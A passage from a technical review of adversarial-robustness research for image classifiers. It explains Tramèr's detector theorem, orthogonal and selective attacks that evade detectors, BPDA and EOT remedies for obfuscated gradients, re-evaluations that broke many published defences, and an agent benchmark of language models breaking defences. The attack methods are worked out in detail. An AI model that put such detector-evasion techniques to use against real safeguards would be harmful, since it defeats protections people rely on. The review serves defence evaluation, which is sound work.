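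Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr added up the false positive rate, the share of adversarial examples missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The sum counts some images twice, so the resulting accuracy is, if anything, lower than what the paper claimed. These are the figures for four detectors that Carlini and others had already evaded:

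| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr calls these implied classifiers far superior to the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but their lead ranges from 2 to 74 percentage points.

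Most of the 12 papers had tested only fixed attacks and taken the results as evidence about all attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did test their detector against adaptive attacks, but their MNIST result shows how weak such attacks can be. The detector supposedly missed at most 5% of adversarial digits with L2 changes of up to 8.9. On average, an MNIST image is much closer than that to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could usually substitute a genuine image of another digit, which a detector should not reject.

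The test can only raise or lower suspicion about a detector, because one that fails might be a real breakthrough and one that passes may still be easy to evade.

### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody can run the classifier's search exactly for a deep network, because it requires solving a hard optimisation problem over all images within ε/2 of the input. So a good detector could exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in reasonable time. The theorem rules this out only if unlimited computing time would not make classifiers much more robust.

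Tramèr gives two reasons to think that more computing power alone would not make classifiers much more robust. Schmidt and colleagues had proved for a simple artificial task that robustness requires more training data, however much computing power is available. And adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images. The construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no more data, so it would be surprising if it produced a far better classifier, even a slow one. Tramèr presents this as current evidence, not as a proof.

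Any known limit on classifiers that holds regardless of computing time implies a limit on detectors. If no classifier for a task can reach a certain robust accuracy at distance ε, no detector can reach that accuracy at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which does not follow from the theorem. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

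Detecting adversarial inputs can be harder than answering them correctly when a task has many correct answers. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They proved that the two problems are again equivalent for classification. But they constructed an artificial generative task in which a defender can answer adversarial inputs correctly but, under cryptographic assumptions, cannot detect them.

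*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of this work, explains why proofs for classification fail for generative tasks. An input has only one correct label, so when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. Generative models can give different answers that are both good, so disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong. The paper also notes that Tramèr's theorem does not apply in its setting, where the attacker may submit any input.

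The theorem assumes a detector that stays fixed during the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender see the unlabelled test images, including any altered ones, before training the final model. They used Tramèr's construction to prove that adding a reject option in this situation can triple the distortion a defender withstands, although their method may not find a suitable model. Their practical algorithm, based on the same idea, reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. The test gives no reason to doubt this figure, because it is below the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255.

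### Attacks that waste their distortion

An implausible claim still needs an attack to refute it, and attacks on detectors are easy to get wrong. Projected gradient descent works well if an attacker only has to fool a classifier within a fixed distortion limit, because the image is easy to pull back within the limit after each step. A detector adds another condition as complicated as the classifier itself, and no simple operation can pull an image back to where the detector accepts it.

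Attackers therefore usually minimise a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, and risk using too much of the distortion on one of the two. Bryniarski and colleagues called this perturbation waste and proposed two remedies.

*Selective* gradient descent works on one condition at a time. While the image lacks the target label, each step follows only the classifier's gradient. Once it has the label, each step follows only the detector's gradient, until the label changes back.

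This can go in circles, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and each step undoes the one before. *Orthogonal* projected gradient descent makes the same choice at each step, but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other condition. Let *u* be the gradient of the classifier's loss and *v* the gradient of the detector's score. While the image lacks the target label, the attacker computes

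$$s = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

and moves the image from *x* to *x* − α*s*. Once the image has the label, *u* and *v* trade places.

Suppose *u* is (1, 0) and *v* is (−0.8, 0.6). Then *u* · *v* is −0.8 and *v* · *v* is 1, so

$$s = (1, 0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.36,\ 0.48).$$

This direction is at right angles to *v*, since −0.8 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score unchanged. The table compares steps of the same small length in this direction and two others.

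| Direction | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient, (1, 0) | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| Sum of both gradients, (0.2, 0.6) | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Orthogonal, (0.36, 0.48) | −0.60 | 0 |

If the detector already accepts the image, its score is low enough, but the sum still uses part of its distortion to lower that score further. The orthogonal step makes almost twice as much progress against the classifier over the same distance.

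The formula printed in the paper reverses the arguments of the projection. In the usual notation, it subtracts the projection of *v* onto *u*, which gives (1.8, 0) in this example. That is just a longer step along the classifier's gradient, and it would raise the detector's score. The accompanying text correctly describes the step as orthogonal to the detector's gradient.

### Four detectors evaded

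Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, all from leading conferences:

- The *trapdoor* or honeypot defence plants weak spots in the classifier during training. Attacks tend to drift towards these spots, and the detector flags images whose neuron activity resembles the planted pattern.
- *Dense Layer Analysis* is Sperl and colleagues' detector for the classifier's inner layers.
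- The *Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector* compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which first applies a wavelet transform to the image. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much.
- A detector from *steganalysis*, the search for messages hidden in pictures, uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows how often the attacks reached a random target label undetected, at a 5% false positive rate. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and 8/255 is about 0.031.

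| Detector | Original tests, limit 0.01 | Selective, limit 0.01 | Orthogonal, limit 0.01 | Orthogonal, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (CIFAR-10) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (CIFAR-10) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

Neither attack is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the simpler selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack at the smaller limit. Even if the defender rejected half of all ordinary images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 62% to 98% of the time at 8/255. For the trapdoor defence, the paper's text gives more than 99.9% under this condition, but its table gives 92%.

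The inventors of the trapdoor defence and of Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the images from Bryniarski and colleagues' attack evaded their detectors. The evidence on steganalysis is less direct because the original detector feeds its statistics to a set of classifiers without usable gradients, which Bryniarski and colleagues replaced with a small neural network. They also warned against applying their attack blindly to new defences, since a future detector may make attacks fail for a different reason.

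### Training a detector against adaptive attacks

Once such attacks exist, a defender can train on them. Metzen and colleagues had already trained a detector against their own joint attack in 2017, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) used the orthogonal attack. It left the classifier unchanged and repeatedly retrained a separate detector on new images made to fool both networks. Before this training, the detectors recognised ordinary projected gradient descent perfectly but did far worse than guessing against the orthogonal attack. Afterwards, the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%.

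This result fails Tramèr's test. The classifiers mislabelled about 7% of ordinary images. Adding 5% for false positives and 2% for missed attacks brings the total error to about 14%, so robust accuracy with rejection is about 86% at 16/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 20 points above the figure Palumbo and colleagues gave as the best.

Another warning sign is that the detectors generally did better as the permitted distortion grew. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16/255 can still use any image allowed under a limit of 8/255, so raising the limit should not make a competent attack less successful. The search must have missed some adversarial examples. One possible reason is its step size of 0.03, about half the largest permitted change. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attack's loss soon stopped falling and stayed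 high. They took this as a sign of resilience, but the same thing happens when a search loses a useful gradient.

More recent results are weaker and more believable. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct labels of images made to fool both networks. The detector rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's label, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of ordinary images.

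They attacked the detector directly with three methods, two of which they had not used in training, and limited changes to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of successful adversarial examples got past the detector with each method. Because the three results are so close, it is less likely that the detector resists only one attack method. Four simpler detectors, which rely on the classifier's confidence or internal activity, let through 98% to 100% when attacked the same way. One was a simplified form of a 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues, for which Tramèr had derived a claim of at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255.

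Training against adaptive attacks accounted for nearly all the improvement. In a separate comparison, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got past the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%. The "activation signatures" in the paper's title, which steer training examples to resemble the target class inside the network, made detection slightly worse. They mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

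By Tramèr's measure, the whole system's robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 is between about 30% and 43% against these attacks. Adversarially trained classifiers do much better at the same distortion without rejecting anything. The system's advantage is that the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy on ordinary images, apart from those the detector rejects.

About 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded the verifier with L2 changes of up to 3.0. That limit allows very large changes. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier had only 30% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, so by the theorem a detector that did well at 3.0 would be remarkable. On STL-10, whose images are larger, only 38% of attacks evaded the verifier with changes of up to 3.0.

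Other recent detectors have also been tested against adaptive attacks, which was unusual among the 14 that Tramèr examined. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks on both the classifier and the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test of a detector that performs well against several attacks after training on only one of them.

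The attack on *USAD*, a statistical detector, has full access to both parts of the defence, but it subtracts a fixed multiple of the detection statistic from the classifier's loss. It can therefore waste effort in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described, so its failure would be weak evidence that the detector works.

### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within a given distance can produce a wrong label without being rejected, so its claims do not depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues published one in 2021 that gives the classifier an extra class for rejected images, as Grosse and colleagues had done in 2017, but uses mathematical bounds on the network's outputs in both training and testing. An image counts as verified if, for every change within the limit, either the correct class or the reject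 class scores at least as high as each wrong class.

The bounds come from following intervals through the network. If two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for each layer gives a range for every logit. The ranges are always valid but grow looser with each layer, so the method fails to verify many safe images.

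Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues added several reject classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022). A single reject class with one more layer could represent the same function, but the extra layer would loosen the bounds. By default, the network used only a few of the new classes. When training encouraged it to use all of them, verified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, compared with a single reject class.

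Certified results agree closely with Tramèr's factor of two. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had a certified accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had 39% at 4/255. The detector had 32% at 16/255, and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. Tramèr admits that the theorem is less informative here, since unlimited computing time would clearly help with certification. But the detector runs efficiently, so the factor of two is a practical gain.

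In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster way to turn robustness into detection because they found that Tramèr's construction took too much computation to deploy. They use the margin, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. Suppose changing an image by a distance of 1 can alter the difference between any two logits by at most 2. An attacker who may change the image by at most 0.5 can then alter that difference by at most 1. The wrong class's logit starts below the correct class's, so it can end up at most 1 above it. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 1 or less is therefore certain to catch the attack, however the attacker found it.

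For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the margin can change, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate the limit near each image. The guarantee then holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example within the permitted distance, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them.

Many ordinary images also have small margins, so the detectors reject them too. At an L2 distance of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of ordinary images, which would make the classifier useless. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this false positive rate to 32.2%, with at least 99% of adversarial examples still rejected. At a distance of 0.1 on a larger ImageNet network, the false positive rate was only 3.6%.

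## Why do defences look stronger than they are?

Defensive distillation looked strong largely because its gradients were useless to existing attacks. Researchers have since re-tested many other defences and found the same fault in new forms, along with badly chosen loss functions and programming errors.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence makes them useless to an attacker. They distinguish three kinds:

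- *Shattered* gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or a numerically unstable calculation.
- *Stochastic*, or random, gradients change from run to run, because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- *Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise in very long calculations, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back into it many times. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, less than a millionth of a billionth of it remains.

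The remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but uses a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step when computing the gradient. If a step *g* cleans the image and leaves it almost the same, the stand-in can simply be "no change":

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Suppose *g* rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, so that 0.40 becomes 0.43. The exact slope is zero, since every value between 0.36 and 0.50 gives the same result. An attacker who assumes a slope of one keeps brightening the pixel by 0.03 per step. The rounded value doesn't change at 0.43, 0.46 or 0.49, but at 0.52 it jumps to 0.57. The stand-in for *g* should be used only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed.

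For random gradients, the attacker averages over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If *t* is a random change to the image, the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

Carlini and Wagner had used a similar method with fixed dropout patterns. Here the attacker draws new samples at every step, so the image cannot become specialised to a few of them.

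The third remedy, reparameterisation, avoids the long calculation. Suppose *g* moves every image to a nearby natural-looking one. The attacker looks for a function *h* whose outputs *g* does not change, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and searches over *z* instead of pixels. The defended output is then *f*(*h*(*z*)), which has a usable gradient.

### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks circumvented six completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack. The figures in the first seven rows are for defences without added adversarial training.

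| Defence | Dataset | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 9% |
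| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. But their own attack on the encoded values was weak. BPDA, using a smooth version of the encoding, reduced the accuracy to zero.

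Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, considered an attack that averages over many sizes and positions, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their attack used a small fixed set of patterns instead and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT makes the averaging feasible by using only a sample of the patterns. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

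Reparameterisation contributed least to these results. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The attackers found adversarial images among the network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. But the real defence searches imperfectly and usually returns a different image, so this attack failed in practice. The attackers then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which similarly moves images towards more natural ones.

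Adversarial training survived. In Mądry and colleagues' version, the trainer looks for weights θ that do well on the worst image within the permitted distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right].$$

Projected gradient descent approximately solves the inner problem at each training step. Attacks still succeeded on about half the images, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They also could not refute the much more modest claim for cascade adversarial training, which was 16% accuracy at half the usual distortion. Mądry and colleagues' method exceeds 70% at that distortion.

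Adding another defence to adversarial training could weaken it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under a stronger attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained the network on images from their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

### False claims and narrow claims

An attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the conditions that the claim covers. Athalye and colleagues therefore kept to each defence's own threat model, meaning its stated limits on what the attacker knows and may change. The longer version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that exceeding those limits often makes it easy to find invisible adversarial examples, but would not disprove the original claims. The researchers also left out a defence that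 claimed only black-box security.

Two groups of defence designers told Carlini and Wagner that their defences' claims were narrower than they looked. One of these defences, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Its designers said it might be stronger against an attacker who did not know the exact process. The attack does not refute this, because it differs from a claim of white-box security, which assumes the attacker knows how the defence works.

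The inventors of the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which measures how an image's distances to its neighbours grow, said that they had not intended it as a defence. But they had also argued that it was hard to evade, and supported this with an adaptive attack that failed. High-confidence adversarial examples evaded it even though the attacker had designed them to fool only the classifier.

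### The thirteen defences of 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, at least in part, using existing techniques. Their estimate for 2020 is a little generous, since they found no adaptive evaluation for three of the thirteen.

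These are their results for eight of the defences on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes: networks answer different yes-or-no questions | 57% | under 5% |
| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training: only the largest values in each layer survive | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity: training rewards disagreement between networks | 48% | 0% |
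| Max-Mahalanobis loss: each class has a fixed target point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR: networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference: the network sees blends with other images | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training: one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training: the defence deletes and reconstructs pixels | 50% | 32% |

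The last three defences kept substantial accuracy, mostly because of adversarial training. The network used for mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy without the defence. The other two defences were less robust than ordinary adversarial training. ME-Net without adversarial training kept 15% accuracy, and training on damaged images seemed to make its underlying network slightly more robust.

Two defences had to be judged by how much an attacker must change an input to fool them. The first compresses images with a Fourier-type transform and is meant to resist changes to a few pixels. An attacker needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to defeat it, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The second detects altered speech by checking whether the first part of a recording gives the same text when transcribed alone. It raised the median distortion an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale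 of 65,536.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### A detector that passed its own adaptive test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed one of the thirteen defences, a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. They suspected that common attacks push an image into a narrow region surrounded by its true class. Noise should then move the logits back towards that class, while the logits of an ordinary image should stay fairly steady.

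Let *y* be the label the classifier gives, *i* another class, and η the noise. The detector measures how much class *i* gains on the label:

$$\Delta_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[ Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y \right] + \left[ Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i \right].$$

It compares this gain with the usual gain for ordinary images and flags the image if any class gains too much. That class also suggests the correct label.

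On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the detector flagged 99.1% of adversarial images and 0.2% of ordinary ones. A second classifier used the same measurements to correct the labels and succeeded on 92.7% of the adversarial images.

Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Following Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, they averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label would survive the noise. They also tried following the gradient through the statistical test, which worked less well. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew the defence could not evade it.

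The averaged attack had addressed only half of the formula. The first bracket is small if the label survives noise, but the second is large if the network is unusually confident without noise, and the attack's loss rewarded confidence. Some invented logits for images labeled "dog" show the problem:

| Image | Dog and cat, no noise | Dog and cat, with noise | Cat's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 10 and 4 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
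| Cat, ordinary attack | 10 and 4 | 6 and 5 | 5 |
| Cat, attack averaged over noise | 20 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 4 |
| Cat, logits copied from a dog | 10 and 4 | 9 and 4 | 1 |

Noise cuts the lead of "dog" from 16 to 12. The detector catches the averaged attack because this fall of 4 exceeds its threshold of 3, even though "dog" still leads.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped trying to maximise the wrong label's lead. They picked an ordinary image *x*ₜ from another class and made the altered image *x*′ imitate its logits, by minimising

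$$\left\| Z(x') - Z(x_t) \right\|_2^2.$$

The new loss alone reduced detection to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged the loss over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector detected none of the adversarial examples. Its accuracy had been 92.7% against an unaware attacker and 56.0% in the inventors' adaptive test.

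Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of the target class, with and without noise, and the detector caught at most 2.2% of the images at a 5% false positive rate. They call averaging over noise the wrong countermeasure, but their results are mixed. At one noise level, averaging alone cut detection to 3.6% at a 1% false positive rate, though detection was 48.8% at a 5% false positive rate.

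They also trained a new detector on the imitating images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after the attacker adapted again. After repeated cycles of attack and retraining, it caught 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can rely on logits, but tests of one network on one dataset are too narrow to support that claim.

Roth and colleagues' observation about common attacks was correct, and Hosseini and colleagues reproduced it. But Roth and colleagues wrongly extended it to every attacker based on one adaptive attack, which they had borrowed from a different defence.

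### How adaptive attacks go wrong

Some of the other inventors among the thirteen stopped their attacks too soon. The ensemble-diversity defence, for example, was tested with only ten steps of projected gradient descent. Tripling the step size reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

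Several attacks optimised the wrong quantity. Asymmetrical adversarial training accepts an image if the detector for its assigned class gives a high score. Its inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but that score might belong to a class the classifier had not chosen, so even a perfect search could end with an image that the defence rejects. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class in turn and raised only that class's score.

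Even evaluators who knew to average over a defence's randomness sometimes did so at the wrong stage. The original evaluation of mixup inference ran several complete attacks and averaged the resulting images. If each attack followed a poor gradient, the averaged image is hardly better. Averaging the gradients at each step lets the attack find a useful direction.

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed another detector, which accepts an image if adding noise doesn't change its label and the image lies close to a class boundary. The paper tested it with an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms and no way to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and used binary search along the line back to the original image until both conditions held. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without triggering the detector.

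The *k*-winners-take-all defence broke gradients on purpose by making the output jump after tiny changes to the image. Averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the image smoothed out the jumps. The defence based on error-correcting codes broke gradients by accident. Its implementation applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which should cancel out but caused numerical errors that ruined the gradient.

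Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the standard automated set of attacks, had only partly broken two of the thirteen defences they studied, both of which they broke completely. Language models have since begun to do some of this design work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real published ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These models date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better.

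### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image before classifying it. In a paper accepted by the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, they claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out impossible results, including an accuracy of about 93% when every pixel could change by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey.

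The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with the much less accurate "no change" stand-in. Carlini removed the stand-in by changing one line, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Diallo and Patras accepted this result and changed the code, three times in all:

1. They added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth version for computing gradients. Its slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so attacks moved away from adversarial examples. With a proper stand-in, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using a model that Carlini had trained with their code. On MNIST, where the step made every pixel black or white, it succeeded on 21%.
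2. They rounded the input to eight levels with no smoothing. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, and accuracy on their own CIFAR-10 model fell to zero.
3. They removed the rounding. Attacking this version raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

According to Carlini, the defence's developers first said that their published experiments had included rounding, and later said that the experiments had not. They also did not check the images from the last attack, despite several requests.

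Sabre's developers replied in writing to an advance copy of the criticisms of their evaluation, and Carlini prints the reply in full. They agreed that accuracy at a distortion of 0.5 should in theory collapse, but said that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the necessary changes. They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and regarded attacks designed against Sabre as future work.

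Carlini answered that the term has a settled meaning and that the Sabre paper never stated the other meaning. Sabre would have failed even under the narrower claim, because projected gradient descent, one of the attacks in the paper's own evaluation, succeeded once it used the correct gradient.

### An error in the attack

Attackers make programming errors too. In November 2024, Zhang and three colleagues reported that they had reduced the accuracy of the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" almost to zero. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found that their attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit on changes to each round separately, starting from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The limit was 8/255, but the total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty.

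Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. The corrected paper by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a second team's independent tests, reports the fall to 11% on CIFAR-10 described earlier. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Replacing the defence's voting rule while computing the attack strengthened the attack more than any other single change. That rule subtracts the highest score in each layer and for each class, then keeps the third-highest result for each class, which gives gradient descent little useful information.

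Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. This does not contradict the 14%, because Fort used a stronger model than the public one. Both figures are far below 48%.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count, because the changes mislead people too. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. Two images are too few to show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own changes looked like the wrong class. They also warned that human-interpretable changes, which the inventors had offered as evidence of robustness, can occur in a model with very little robustness.

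### Defences that are hard to differentiate

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it over dozens of steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. Computing an exact gradient through all the steps takes a lot of memory, so the original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known version, used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this approximation because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Two later attacks improved on it, but *ADBM* (2024) found them still insufficient and measured 42% to 49% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, depending on the amount of noise. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues then traced further errors to the way programs computed gradients through the diffusion steps, and released a corrected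 method called DiffBreak.

Some defences of this type have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image compression as a way to remove adversarial changes. One compression model failed under adaptive attacks, but models that reconstruct realistic detail lost little accuracy. Attacks with the true gradient were the best or nearly the best, as expected when nothing hides the gradient. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, attacks with a substitute gradient sometimes did better.

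Gradients can also fail where nobody intended a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting ballots, one iterative attack left 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel to any value. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes strong gradient masking in networks without rounding or any other step that blocks gradients. The problem extends to privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tests defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images, and finds that the attacks recover substantially more after simple adaptive changes.

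Even variants of adversarial training can mask gradients. *Auto-ART* cites work by Li and colleagues which found that certain settings make TRADES, a widely used variant, look more robust than it is. Adversarial training in general has still withstood adaptive attacks, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against types of change absent from training.

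## What must an evaluation of a defence show?

A defence is robust if no attack within certain limits can succeed. Testers can try only some of these attacks, so a defence's survival is little evidence of robustness unless they also show that their attacks would have exposed a weak defence. Carlini and Wagner gave brief instructions for such tests in 2016 and 2017. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded them into detailed guidelines. Its co-authors included Papernot, who had helped to invent defensive distillation, and Mądry, whose version of adversarial training had survived the tests of 2018.

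### From two tests to a checklist

In their 2016 paper on the three attacks, Carlini and Wagner asked defenders to run two tests, both of which defensive distillation failed. Defenders should run a strong attack directly on the defended network, and should show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network do not transfer to the defended one.

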